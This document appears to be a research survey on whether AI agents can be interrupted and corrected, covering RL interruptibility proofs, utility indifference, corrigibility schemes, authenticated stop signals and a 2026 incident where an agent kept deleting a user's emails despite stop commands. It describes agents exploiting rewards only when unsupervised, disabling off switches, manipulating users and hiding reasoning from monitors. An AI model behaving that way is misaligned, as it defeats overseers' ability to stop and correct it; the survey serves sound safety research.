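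Their own test environment has a supervisor with an imperfect check. The agent chooses between doing a task in a simulation and doing it in reality, and 10% of the time it gets the opposite of its choice. In the simulation, completing the task earns 0 and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1. In reality, these earn 2 and 3. Before a real task, the supervisor runs the agent's policy in the simulation. If it exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task, which costs the agent 3. Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 training runs. The averages in the last column follow from these rewards:

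| Algorithm | Choice | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |
| Honest policy, for comparison | Reality | Completes | Completes | 1.8 |

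Empirical Sarsa learned to stay where nobody supervised it. The evolution strategy learned to behave well during the check and exploit the flaw afterwards. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa earn the least reward, but Langlois and Everitt argue that they are the safest of the four because the supervisor keeps catching them and can see that something is wrong with the reward.

The same results show the main drawback of hiding overrides from the agent. The Q-learning agent would keep attempting the forbidden action forever, because it never learns that the supervisor objects. This is acceptable as long as a supervisor is always there and corrects the reward. If the supervisor leaves, the agent carries out the forbidden action.

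Blindness to overrides also extends to damage. In another of Leike and colleagues' grids, the agent can drink whisky on its way to the goal. The drink earns a small reward but makes most of its later moves random. Langlois and Everitt trained their four algorithms on a smaller version of this grid and on the off-switch grid, with 15 runs each:

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
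|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

No algorithm behaved as its designers would want in both grids, though the result for Virtual Sarsa with the off switch is less certain because individual runs fluctuated between strategies. An agent that learns only from executed actions can't tell whether drunkenness or a supervisor changed its action.

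Designers can treat the two differently by choosing which action to record. If the program records the drunk agent's intended moves, Q-learning treats the stumbling as a property of the world and avoids the whisky. This deliberately repeats the recording error from the two-state example. The method requires designers to decide in advance which modifications the agent should learn about, and it doesn't work for a supervisor who inspects the agent's whole policy.

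### When the agent needs to know

Orseau and Armstrong's argument assumes that the reward is correct. If it isn't, an override may be the only sign of what people want, and an agent that mistakes the forced action for its own choice loses that information. Even with a correct reward, it is sometimes better for the agent to know about an interruption in advance. Orseau and Armstrong mention an agent that people switch off every night at 2 a.m. It should bring its work to a safe state beforehand, which it can do only if it expects the interruption. They think this case may require a completely different solution.

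Hiding overrides also stops working when several agents learn at once. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the car behind. Both cars get more reward for going faster and lose a little if they follow too closely. Adam often takes over to brake, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare to brake when Bob's car is close behind. Bob's car can therefore learn to tailgate, because that keeps the traffic moving. Adam's controls still work, but he is afraid to use them when he needs to brake on a snowy road.

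Nobody ever interrupted Bob's car. It learned from the interruptions of another agent, which it experienced simply as slow traffic. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove the general point with a game in which two agents each choose 0 or 1 and both earn 1 if they match. Operators sometimes force the first agent to choose 0 and the second to choose 1. Suppose that the second agent currently prefers 1 and picks at random with a probability of ε. When the first agent plays 0, it earns the point with a probability of

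(1 − θ) × ε/2

because the second agent plays 0 only if nobody interrupts it and its random pick happens to be 0. With ε = 0.2, the probability is 10% without interruptions and 1% if θ is 0.9. The first agent sees only its own choice and the reward, so it concludes that 0 is a worse choice than it really is. Q-learning doesn't protect it, since the interruption changed someone else's action.

If every agent can see what all the others did, Q-learning is safe again, because each agent can link the reward to the full combination of actions. In large groups this is often impractical. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore assume that after each step every agent receives a signal that says whether any of them was interrupted. The training program then drops, or prunes, the affected steps:

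P_INT(E) = (e_t : Θ_t = 0)

Here E is the sequence of experiences e_t, and Θ_t is 1 if anyone was interrupted at step t and 0 otherwise.

With several learners, there may be no single best policy for each to approach, so El Mhamdi and colleagues use a different definition, dynamic safe interruptibility. It requires that agents keep exploring and that what an agent learns from a given state and action not depend on how often people interrupt. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that pruning achieves this for agents that learn independently, but the same agents don't meet the definition without the interruption signal.

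This is a case for showing the interruption to the learning process, but the goal is the same as in hiding it, which is to keep the agent from learning from the interruption. The agent learns that an interruption happened and then discards everything from that step, including anything it could have learned from what the human knew. The signal could even go only to the training program, so that the agent never sees it.

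### What pruning leaves out

Pruning discards a lot of data. If each of ten agents is interrupted independently in 10% of steps, only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the steps have no interruption. The proof also covers only agents that use lookup tables. El Mhamdi and colleagues warn that a neural network might learn too much from the states that interruptions lead to, and suggest that training could give more weight to experience from long after an interruption.

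A more serious limit concerns when people interrupt. The guarantee requires that

P(Θ | x, a, y, r) = P(Θ | x, a)

where x is the state, a the joint action, y the next state and r the reward. Interruptions may depend on where the agents are and what they do, but not on how it turns out. If people interrupt only when an action leads to one particular state, pruning removes every record of that state, and the agent learns that it can't get there.

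People supervising a coding agent often react to results. Suppose it deletes 100 files, of which 20 turn out to be in use, and the user steps in for 15 of those. Pruning removes these 15 cases. Only 5 of the remaining 85 deletions did harm, so the agent would estimate the risk at about 6% instead of the true 20%. The more reliably the user catches bad deletions, the safer deletion looks in the remaining data. Orseau and Armstrong give a similar warning in a footnote about removing interrupted histories.

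### An agent that can read about its interruptions

All these proofs concern what an agent learns from rewards. The table in the two-state example contains values for moves and nothing about operators, buttons or why people press them. A language model has been trained on text about all of these before its first task, and it can infer that an agent will not finish its job if someone halts it, even if it has never lost a reward that way. Arbital's *Utility indifference* makes this point about any goal-directed reasoner that understands the world well enough to see that a shutdown would leave its goals unmet. By default, such a reasoner will resist shutdown, however its rewards were recorded. GreaterWrong's *Interruptibility* accordingly treats what an agent learns from interruptions as one part of the larger problem of building an AI that lets its makers correct it.

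Orseau and Armstrong give a partial answer, because their results aren't limited to tables. They prove a weaker form of safe interruptibility for an idealised planner that can learn any deterministic, computable environment. No real computer could run this planner, but the proof shows that an agent can plan far ahead and still accept interruptions. It treats the interruption as part of the agent's policy, outside the environment that the planner learns to predict. A language-model agent, however, usually encounters interruptions within its environment, as a notice from the harness or a message from the user.

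Developers could strip out these traces. Codex's history lacked them until January 2026, so the model could repeat aborted work. A Q-learning agent in a grid doesn't need to remember an interruption, because it can choose its next move from its current position alone. A language model decides what to do next from the history, and if the stop isn't recorded there, the job appears unfinished.

Developers commonly train language models with policy-gradient methods, which offer little protection either. Orseau and Armstrong say it is unclear whether such methods, which include A2C, can easily be made safely interruptible. If interrupted sessions receive less reward, this training lowers the probability of the choices that led to them, much as Sarsa did in state 1.

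A developer can, however, tell the agent in its context that a person stopped the work, while leaving the reward lost through the stop out of the training calculations. One method, described on GreaterWrong, is to update the agent after an interruption as if it had received exactly the reward it expected. In the two-state example, that would leave the value of a at 2. The agent could then use what the person told it without learning that interruptions reduce its reward. Arbital's objection would still apply, since the agent could conclude by reasoning that it should avoid being stopped.

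### Safe because it misread the tile

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) ran the off-switch test on four language models. They gave each model the grid as text and the available moves. The prompt didn't mention the goal, the rewards or what the tiles do. Each model played 100 episodes of up to 50 steps and could see the previous four steps.

Qwen3-235B-Thinking mistook the interruption tile, marked "I", for an object to collect. Çağatan and Zhao discovered this by reading its reasoning, in which the model concluded, after the tile had frozen it, that the object "must have been picked up". Judged by its scores alone, it looked like a model that accepts interruptions. Its safety score was 41.27, close to the 42 for the direct route, and its average reward was −1.64, roughly what an agent would earn if it always took the direct route and froze half the time.

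The model accepted the interruption because it didn't know what the interruption was. Hiding overrides is meant to keep an agent similarly unaware, and this result shows that a good score is little guide to how the agent will behave if it later finds out. A low score is just as hard to interpret. GPT-4.1-mini scored −45.92, close to the −50 of an agent that never reaches the goal, so it was probably lost rather than resisting. Leike and colleagues had already warned that their score can be unreliable if an agent knows in advance whether it will be interrupted, since it could then behave well only in the episodes that count toward the score. A language model might learn this from a calendar or a message.

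Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models with reinforcement learning, but on four other grids, so their results don't show whether a language model would learn to press the button. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* comes closer to learning from interruptions. Its agents are told how the moves work in the off-switch grid but not what is dangerous, and they have to discover the safe behaviour from experience and one-bit danger warnings. The paper also transfers the same problems to more realistic tasks, such as migrating a database. The agent is supposed to notice the warning and change its behaviour, which is the opposite of hiding interruptions from it. But a one-bit warning doesn't include what was wrong, while a user's message such as "leave those files, Anna needs them until Friday" gives the reason and a date.

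### Interruptions that carry information

Recent tests of language models mostly use interruptions of this more informative kind. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tests six models as web agents, including three versions of Claude. The user adds, revises or withdraws a requirement while the agent is working. By default, the message arrives after 60% of the steps the agent needed when it wasn't interrupted. The message doesn't reset anything, and it contains information the agent needs to finish the task. Orseau and Armstrong's robot loses nothing if it never learns why someone carried it indoors, but a web agent that missed such a message would complete the wrong task.

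*Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) tests interruptions that arrive while a model is reasoning. In one set of tests, the model has to stop thinking and answer at once. In the other, the problem changes while the model is working on it, as when a colleague edits the code that an agent is about to modify. The usual solution is to abort and start again, which would mean the model doesn't have to interpret the interruption, but loses the work it has done.

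*IHBench* (2026) tests what a voice agent says after it has been interrupted. In its example, an agent is explaining which documents an insurance claim requires when the user cuts in to say that the address they gave was their work address, not their home address. The agent has to recognise this as a correction to an earlier answer, change the address, and continue at the right step without repeating what the user has already heard. To do this, it needs to know that it was interrupted and how much of its sentence it had already spoken. A full transcript of the planned sentence would mislead it, just as an unexecuted command in the record misled the Q-learning agent.

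These tests concern how an agent adapts within one task. They don't show what a model would learn if developers trained it on thousands of interrupted sessions. Such training could produce the effects that Langlois and Everitt found in small grids.

El Mhamdi and colleagues' problem of several learners also arises when agents delegate work. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that stopping one agent isn't enough if it has handed parts of its task to others, and that the system must keep track of every process it started. They also want a safe way to resume after a mistaken stop. Suppose someone halts a subagent that is testing new code, so the main agent receives no result. If the main agent doesn't know about the halt, it may conclude that the test program is broken and publish the code without testing it, much as Bob's car mistook Adam's braking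 for ordinary traffic.

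## What if the agent can cause the stop signal itself?

An agent can correctly identify a stop signal and still have caused it. A coding agent that controls the keyboard could press the stop key itself. It could also warn the user about a made-up disk failure, and the user would then press the key. In the second case the user makes the decision, so even a perfect record of who issued the signal would list the user. The same is true when a user types "Yes, delete them" after reading the agent's misleading summary.

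Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it. For an agent with a shutdown button, they list five conditions:

1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to cause a press in some other way.
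4. It creates other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise it pursues its normal task.

The difficulty is to remove the incentive to prevent a press without creating an incentive to cause one.

### A stop worth too little or too much

Suppose an agent chooses whatever has the highest expected value. Its task is worth 10 if it keeps running, and there is a 50% chance that the user will press the stop button. The agent can leave the button alone, or it can put effort into lowering the chance of a press to 10% or raising it to 90%. Changing the chance in either direction reduces the value of the task to 9.

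If being stopped is worth 1, leaving the button alone has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5. Preventing a press has an expected value of 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2, so the agent prevents it. If being stopped is worth 15, the agent does best by causing a press:

| Value of a stop | Leave the button alone | Prevent a press | Cause a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | **8.2** | 1.8 |
| 15 | 12.5 | 9.6 | **14.4** |

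Soares and colleagues consider the second mistake potentially very dangerous, because an agent that can't reach the button might deliberately cause harm so that its programmers press it.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a more general proof by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Under six assumptions about how an agent forms preferences and plans, the agent will reliably prevent or cause a press of the shutdown button, depending on which outcome it prefers. One assumption is that the agent cares only about outcomes and not about whether it tampered with the button. Language models may not fit these assumptions, but *ShutdownMod* (2026) and Thorstad both describe tests in which models sometimes did not comply with a stop they had received.

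### Paying the difference

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed a correction that makes the two outcomes equally valuable to the agent. In Soares and colleagues' version, U_N is the value of normal operation, U_S is a value that rewards shutting down, and a is the agent's action before anyone decides whether to press the button. The agent maximises

U = U_N if nobody presses the button

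U = U_S + f(a) if somebody does

with the correction term

f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a]

where E stands for the expected value. The first part of f compensates the agent for what it would have gained by running, and the second part takes away what it gains from the stop.

In the example, if the agent leaves the button alone, a stop worth 1 gets a correction f of 10 − 1 = 9, and a stop worth 15 gets 10 − 15 = −5. Either way, stopping is worth 10, the same as running. If the agent tampers with the button, running and stopping are both worth 9. The agent therefore has no reason to give up even a little value to change the chance of a press. After a press, f is fixed and the agent can no longer affect it, so the best it can do is shut down.

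Giving a stop a fixed value of 10 would also work here, but only while running stays worth 10. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that wins the lottery. Running is now worth much more to the agent, so it again has a reason to prevent a stop. The value of a stop therefore has to change with the value of running.

### Pressing the button on bad news

The formula makes the agent plan as if nobody will press the button, and Soares and colleagues show how this goes wrong. Suppose the agent values a coin landing heads at 10 and tails at 0. If it only watches the coin, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so E[U_N | no press] is 10. The correction gives the agent the same 10 if the button is pressed. The agent therefore expects 10 from building the arm, although the coin still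 lands tails half the time.

A coding agent could do the same with a script that triggers a stop whenever its tests fail. The agent would then be compensated as if the tests had passed. Arbital describes a similar failure in a related formula, where the agent behaves as if the probability of a press were fixed. With an asteroid approaching, such an agent would commit to pressing the button if the asteroid hits, as though that commitment made a hit less likely.

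Conversely, if people tend to stop the agent after events it considers very good, the agent gains by changing that tendency, which could mean manipulating people.

The second flaw is that the agent has no incentive to make sure a stop also reaches the agents and machines it creates. In Soares and colleagues' example, an agent writes software for heavy construction machinery and can make the machines halt when someone presses the agent's stop button. Suppose this safeguard would lower the task's value by 0.01, while a stop without it would lower U_S by 1,000. The correction term offsets the full 1,000, so the agent leaves out the safeguard to keep the 0.01. An agent that delegates to subagents would similarly give up no task value to make sure a stop reaches them.

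Soares and colleagues thought counterfactual reasoning might fix the first flaw. They considered the second harder to fix, because compensating the agent for losses after a stop is central to the method.

### Which stops did the agent cause?

Another possible fix is to count only stops that the agent didn't cause. This rule could reasonably apply to what the agent gains from a stop, but not to whether it obeys. Otherwise an agent could ignore a stop because its own behaviour had provoked it.

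Even for the agent's gains, "did not cause" is hard to define. One test is whether the stop would have come if the agent had done nothing. Like Wilkins and Stathis's comparison with doing nothing, this test counts almost every human reaction as the agent's own effect. The agent would be treated as not causing a stop only if the stop was unrelated to its behaviour, such as one from a user closing their laptop for the night.

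Another test is whether the agent changed the probability of a stop. These made-up figures show why that isn't enough:

| What the agent does | Chance of a stop | What its designers would want |
|---|---|---|
| Invents a disk failure | Rises from 5% to 90% | Discourage it |
| Admits that it deleted the wrong folder | Rises from 5% to 90% | Encourage it |
| Makes sure its subagent also obeys stops, which reassures the user | Falls from 5% to 1% | Encourage it |

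The subagent example comes from Soares and colleagues, who warn that changing the chance of a button press is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. They also doubt that penalizing manipulation would work, because an agent that still gains from a press would look for ways to cause one that the definition of manipulation doesn't cover.

Some researchers don't want to rule out self-caused stops. Thorstad drops the condition that excludes them from his definition of the problem, since an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage a shutdown. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, considers a mechanism that shuts a system down automatically once its general capability reaches a set level. Goldstein and Robinson, in *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), go further and defend building agents whose goal is to be shut down. They accept that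 such an agent has an incentive to manipulate people into stopping it, but consider the problem less serious than Soares and colleagues do. An agent that can press its own off button has no need to manipulate anyone, but it also needs a reason to do useful work first.

Armstrong originally advised tying the correction to something like a quantum measurement, whose probability the agent can't change, which avoided the question of cause. But a person's decision to press a button depends on what the agent does, and this dependence is what makes people useful as overseers. The agent would learn nothing about its behaviour from a stop that came at random.

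Arbital describes a proposal by Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor that lets the agent ignore the causes of a press while it plans. The agent treats the press as an intervention, like the coin toss that decided whether to take an umbrella. Setting the button to "not pressed" doesn't change how the coin lands, so building the arm no longer raises the agent's prospects above 5. But Arbital reports a suspicion that such an agent might give the actual world a very low probability, because it ignores the real connection between the press and other events. If a user presses the button because there is smoke in the server room, the agent needs that connection to infer that something is wrong.

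### Safety values in strict order

Designers don't have to classify each stop if they give the agent no reason to seek or prevent one. Nayebi (2025) tries to do this in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* with five separate scores, weighted so that safety always outweighs the task.

Nayebi proves the basic result for the partially observable off-switch game, in which an assistant and a human each see only part of the situation. The assistant has an action in mind and can disable the off switch and act, wait for the human, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either allows the action or turns the assistant off. The assistant can also send the human a message. The weights in this table are an example that meets the proof's requirements when the task score lies between −1 and 1, and the smallest side effect that has to outweigh the task scores −0.5:

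| Score | How the assistant earns or loses it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for either other move | 10 |
| Switch access | Loses up to 1 for changing whether the switch works | 8 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if everything it says is true, −1 otherwise | 6 |
| Caution | Loses up to 1 for side effects | 5 |
| Task | Between −1 and 1 for usefulness | 1 |

Waiting instead of disabling the switch gains 20 points for deference. Disabling it could gain at most 12 + 5 + 2 = 19 points from truthfulness, caution and the task. The best assistant therefore always waits, however useful its action seems. It doesn't switch itself off either, since that would also lose the 20 points. Nayebi proves that it also keeps the switch working, tells the truth, minimises side effects and then does the task as well as these limits allow.

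The result holds whatever the two players can see. In earlier work on the game, the assistant waited because the human might know better, and giving the human more information could sometimes make the assistant less willing to wait. Here the weights alone are enough to make it wait. This makes the theorem less surprising, because the largest weight directly rewards the behaviour the theorem guarantees. The theorem shows that the five values are compatible in this game, but not how to give them to an agent. Nayebi says the results are not a ready-made solution for current language models.

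The 2025 version measures side effects by comparing the situation after the assistant's move with the situation before it. If the human walked over to the switch for an unrelated reason, the comparison would count this against the assistant. Nayebi's 2026 revision instead compares the result with what would have happened if the assistant had done nothing while everyone else carried on. It also suggests a measure for self-caused stops, which is supposed to penalise any rise or fall in the chance that someone presses OFF.

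As written, however, this measure uses the highest chance of a press that any behaviour of the human and the surroundings could produce. If a user is sitting at the switch, that chance is 100% whatever the assistant says, so the measure would detect an assistant that blocked the switch but not one that talked the user into pressing it. A truthful assistant can't persuade the user with lies, but it can still choose which true things to mention. Nayebi answers that the caution score blocks true but misleading statements that lead to irreversible outcomes. This works only if the designers include a measure that such statements change.

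Using the actual chance that the user presses OFF would create the opposite problem. An assistant that deleted the wrong folder would lose caution points if admitting it led the user to press OFF, but it would lose nothing by staying silent, because an empty message counts as true in the truthfulness score.

A further theorem gives an upper bound on the probability that the assistant ever acts without approval, lies or causes an irreversible side effect over many rounds, even if it has learned its values imperfectly and creates subagents with the same values. But the conditions are very restrictive. The safety margin for caution, which is always smaller than the caution weight, must exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest total score possible in one round, where γ is the discount factor. The required gaps between the weights make that total more than 4.5 times the caution weight, so the conditions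 can hold only if γ is below 0.1. A reward in the next round then counts for less than a tenth of the same reward now. For such values of γ, the bound also contains a factor of more than a billion after only ten rounds, whereas a coding agent can make hundreds of tool calls for one request, so the bound is of little use unless the errors are tiny.

### Refusing at no cost

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, starts from an agent that is free to refuse. It can reject a stop, or any other change to its goal, at no cost. It then gains nothing by spending effort on disabling the button or deceiving the user, because refusing is cheaper. The next step is to reward the agent for each action as if it were going to refuse, and to add a small bonus if it chooses to accept:

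R(s, a, accept) = Q(s, a, refuse) + δ

R(s, a, refuse) = Q(s, a, refuse)

Here s is the situation, a is the action, and δ is the bonus. Q(s, a, refuse) is the total reward the agent predicts under its original goal if it takes the action and refuses any stop. The agent receives R as soon as it has chosen, and ignores later rewards.

Suppose an agent has to cross a tile that may trigger a stop, and reaching its target is worth 10. Disabling the tile first takes a detour that costs 1, and deliberately triggering a stop costs 2. In this example the tile stops an agent half the time, and δ is 0.1:

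| Plan | Value under the original goal | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight there, refuse a stop | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight there, accept a stop | 5 | **10.1** |
| Disable the tile first, accept a stop | 9 | 9.1 |
| Trigger a stop on purpose and accept it | −2 | 8.1 |

The agent now goes straight to the target and accepts a stop if one comes. It earns the bonus for being willing to stop, whether or not anyone stops it, so it has no reason to cause a stop. If it earned the bonus only when a stop arrived, a large enough bonus would make it try to get stopped.

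The method also avoids the problem with the coin. Utility indifference is based on what the agent can expect if nobody presses the button. Because the arm presses it after tails, that case includes only heads. Hudson's formula is instead based on what the agent can expect if it refuses to stop, and refusing after tails leaves the coin showing tails. The agent therefore expects 5 with or without the arm and has no reason to build it.

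Hudson proves that this transformation doesn't reduce the agent's performance on its original task before a stop signal arrives. The proof assumes that the same action has the same results whatever goal the agent has. That assumption would fail if people supervised an agent less closely because they knew it accepted stops. The method also doesn't discourage the agent from preventing a stop when doing so wouldn't hurt its performance. If two commands do a job equally well and one of them happens to disable the stop key, the agent has no reason to choose the other. Hudson therefore advises developers to make sure that disabling the stop channel always makes the agent do at least slightly worse at its task.

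Planning as if it will refuse also gives the agent no reason to prepare for a stop. An agent halfway through moving a database won't save its progress just because someone may halt it. Hudson leaves it to the original goal to prevent harm caused by the shutdown itself, so that goal would have to include a reason to work in a way that is safe to interrupt.

An earlier version of the paper tested the method on small neural networks. In one test, a tile on the way to the target issued a legitimate shutdown signal 90% of the time, and agents could disable the tile first. Across 64 training runs, agents with the transformation accepted the shutdown in 92% of cases and never disabled the tile. Standard agents accepted it in 8%. Agents that could not refuse the shutdown disabled the tile in 80% of cases, as the theory predicts.

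A large reward for accepting a shutdown raised acceptance to only 9%, and those agents didn't return to the tile to trigger another signal, although that would have earned them more. All the agents had first practiced refusing shutdowns, which may explain why the reward had little effect. Agents did cause signals themselves in a second test, where they collected fruit and picking certain unripe fruit led to a change of goal. Agents with a large reward for accepting the change often ignored ripe fruit next to them to look for the fruit that would trigger it.

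The current version adds a test on language models that uses only instructions in the prompt. Hudson reports that these instructions greatly reduced how often models disguised their reasoning to avoid being caught by a monitor and shut down. This is evidence that models can follow the idea when told to, but not that training would make them keep following it.

The transformation also applies only to signals that arrive through channels the developers designated. Even an agent with the right incentives would carry on if it mistook the user's stop signal for a line in its own plan, because it would not recognize that there was a signal to accept.

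## Can signals be marked so that the agent need not guess their source?

Even an agent that is willing to stop has to recognise the stop signal. Developers can make this easier by marking signals with their source. They can build the mark into the numbers the model computes with, have the harness check it before the model reads the message, or connect the stop to a mechanism that works regardless of what the model reads. A check further from the model is less affected by the model's mistakes, but also less able to take account of what the message means.

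### A mark on every token

Role tags are reserved tokens that mark only the start and end of a stretch of text. In a long message, the opening tag may be thousands of tokens away from the relevant word, and models often judge the source of text by its style when the style conflicts with the tag. Several research groups have therefore tried to mark each token separately.

A model represents every token as a list of numbers called an embedding. The method in *Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024) adds a second list, which stands for the source:

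**x** = **e**(t) + **s**(h)

Here **e**(t) is the embedding of token t, and **s**(h) is the embedding of source h, numbered from 0 to 3. The model learns the source embeddings during instruction tuning, together with its other parameters. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning* (2025), which extends the method, gives an example with four sources: system, user, data and the model's output. Under that scheme, an agent's own messages would have a mark that nothing else in the context has.

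Suppose an embedding has only two entries and the one for "stop" is (2, 1). If the source embedding is (0, 0.5) for the user and (0, −0.5) for the model's output, the model receives (2, 1.5) when the user wrote "stop" and (2, 0.5) when the model wrote it. Every token from the same source shifts by the same amount, so the last word of a long message is marked as clearly as the first. The extension adds another learned list of numbers for each source, which a later part of the network uses to adjust tokens individually.

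*ASIDE* (2025) describes a method that rotates the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees, instead of adding to it, and leaves instruction embeddings unchanged. In two dimensions, this turns (3, 4) into (−4, 3), which has the same length but is perpendicular to the original. To find the best angle, the researchers trained versions of Qwen3-8B with eight angles from 22.5 to 180 degrees and scored how well each kept instructions and data apart. The 90-degree version scored highest, at 71.4%, which is still well short of complete separation. Scores fell as the angle moved away from 90 degrees in either direction.

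The third method uses the position number that a model receives with each token. Wang and colleagues changed these numbers to also show where one role's text ends. For example, if the system's text occupies positions 1 to 50, the user's text could begin at 551 instead of 51. The gap marks the boundary without changing the order of the words. Wang and colleagues report that models trained this way distinguish the roles more clearly and depend less on the two shortcuts described earlier, which are the type of task and closeness to the beginning.

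That method suits a prompt with one boundary better than an agent's context. A jump shows that the source has changed but doesn't identify the new one. An agent's context may also change source a thousand times, and at 500 numbers per jump, the gaps would use up half a million positions. Rotation is limited in a different way, because it provides only two labels, instructions and data. If the harness labels the agent's notes file as instructions, the agent may obey its own old "yes". If the harness labels the file as data, the agent may ignore a user's order that it copied there.

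All these marks also depend on being assigned correctly. In *ASIDE*, the deployer decides which text is instructions and which is data, so an email service would label incoming emails as data. If a harness assigns the wrong label, as Dwyer suspected Claude Code of doing, a stronger mark makes the agent more likely to trust that label.

In the earlier illustration, the label, a learned mark, changed the odds about a text's author by a factor of 4, and style changed them by a factor of 20. Suppose the user writes a sentence approving a deletion, and it sounds like the agent. For the agent to be 99% sure that the user wrote it, the label's factor would have to rise from 4 to about 2,000. A program that checks a mark by comparing two numbers doesn't have to consider style.

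### A key, a run and a counter

The standard cryptographic tool for such a comparison is the message authentication code, a short number calculated from a message and a secret key. Anyone with the key can repeat the calculation and compare the results, but without the key it is practically impossible to find the right code for a new message.

Suppose the user's phone and the harness share a key that the agent can't read. With every order, the phone sends

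code = MAC(key, run identifier ‖ counter ‖ message)

where MAC is the function that calculates the code and ‖ means that the parts are joined together. The run identifier names the current session, and the counter rises by one with each message. The harness accepts an order only if the code matches, the run is the current one and the counter is higher than in the last order it accepted.

In the shared-folder example, let the current run be "cleanup-7" and the last accepted counter 12. The agent has "Stop, leave the files alone" in its plan and in its notes when the user sends the same words:

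| What the harness finds | Code | Run | Counter | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's new message | Matches | cleanup-7 | 13 | Accepts it as an order |
| The line in the agent's plan | None | None | None | Treats it as the agent's text |
| The line in the notes file | None | None | None | Treats it as file content |
| An order from an hour ago, copied with its code | Matches | cleanup-7 | 9 | Rejects it as old |
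| An order from yesterday, copied with its code | Matches | cleanup-6 | 31 | Rejects it as from another run |
| "Stop, delete the files", with the code from message 13 | Doesn't match | cleanup-7 | 14 | Rejects it as altered |

The fourth and fifth rows show why a code alone isn't enough. Anyone who copies a message can copy its code too, and the code will still match. Only the run identifier and the counter show that the order is old. The counter also reveals missing messages. If message 15 arrives right after message 13, the harness should pause and ask the phone to resend message 14, which may have been a stop.

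The harness has to do this checking because a language model can't reliably carry out the calculation. The model would also need the key in its context, where it could use it to sign its own messages.

Refusing to treat an old order as a new signal doesn't cancel the order, so the harness can keep a list of accepted orders that the user hasn't withdrawn. If the harness has to shorten the history during a long session, it can reinsert these orders word for word. The agent then doesn't have to treat its own copy in the notes file as authoritative.

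An approval must also specify what the user approved. Even if "Yes, delete them" carries a valid code, the agent could change what "them" refers to after the user has agreed. The phone can therefore display the list of files and include a hash of it in the message. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the list changes, so if the agent adds a 101st file, the approval no longer matches the list. The harness can still pause and ask about a stop that has no valid code, but it should never act on an approval without one.

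### The inbox that kept emptying

Even an authenticated stop can fail if the harness only passes it to the model and waits for the model to act. An incident from February 2026 shows how this kind of stop can fail a user. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety and alignment at Meta, had given her inbox to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that ran on a Mac mini in her home and took messages from her phone. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Yue had tried the same arrangement on a test inbox for weeks. In the real inbox, the agent began deleting emails without asking for the confirmation she had required.

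Yue repeatedly typed stop commands on her phone, but the agent kept deleting, according to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*. She then ran to the computer. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes a screenshot in which she tells the agent that she couldn't stop it until she had "killed all the processes on the host".

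The reports agree on this sequence, but they draw on Yue's posts and screenshots, so they don't independently confirm one another. They also differ on how much the agent deleted. Goldman writes that it deleted the entire inbox, while the AI-generated summary in OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) mentions hundreds of emails.

Yue suspects that her original instruction was lost in compaction, the harness's shortening of a long history, because her real inbox was much larger than the test inbox and the session outgrew the context. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* adds that she had earlier removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, though she may have missed one. Compaction would explain why the agent stopped asking for confirmation, but it less easily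 explains why the stop messages failed. Yue sent them after the deletions had begun, so they would have been among the newest text in the context.

Another possible cause is the delay before a message reaches the model. OpenClaw's documentation describes four ways to handle a message that arrives during a run. By default, the harness adds it to the run at the next "model boundary". Two other settings hold it until the run ends. The fourth, "interrupt", aborts the run and starts again with the new message. According to *Slash commands*, a user can also abort the current run by typing "/stop". The documentation may not match the version that Yue used, and the screenshots don't show when or whether her messages reached the model.

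OpenClaw's test release 2026.2.24, numbered for the day after Yue's post, made the harness itself recognise more ways of saying stop. The release notes (OpenClaw, 2026) list "stop openclaw", "please stop", stop words in several other languages and the exact phrase "do not do that". The harness reacts only if the phrase is the whole message, so "don't stop until you reach May" does not halt the agent, but "Stop, leave the files alone" would presumably still go to the model as ordinary text.

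After Yue killed the processes, the agent admitted breaking her rule and promised it wouldn't happen again. That promise was also text in its context, so the next compaction could remove it as easily as the original instruction. A harness that required a signed approval for each batch of deletions would have enforced the rule even if it was no longer in the model's context.

### Halting without the model

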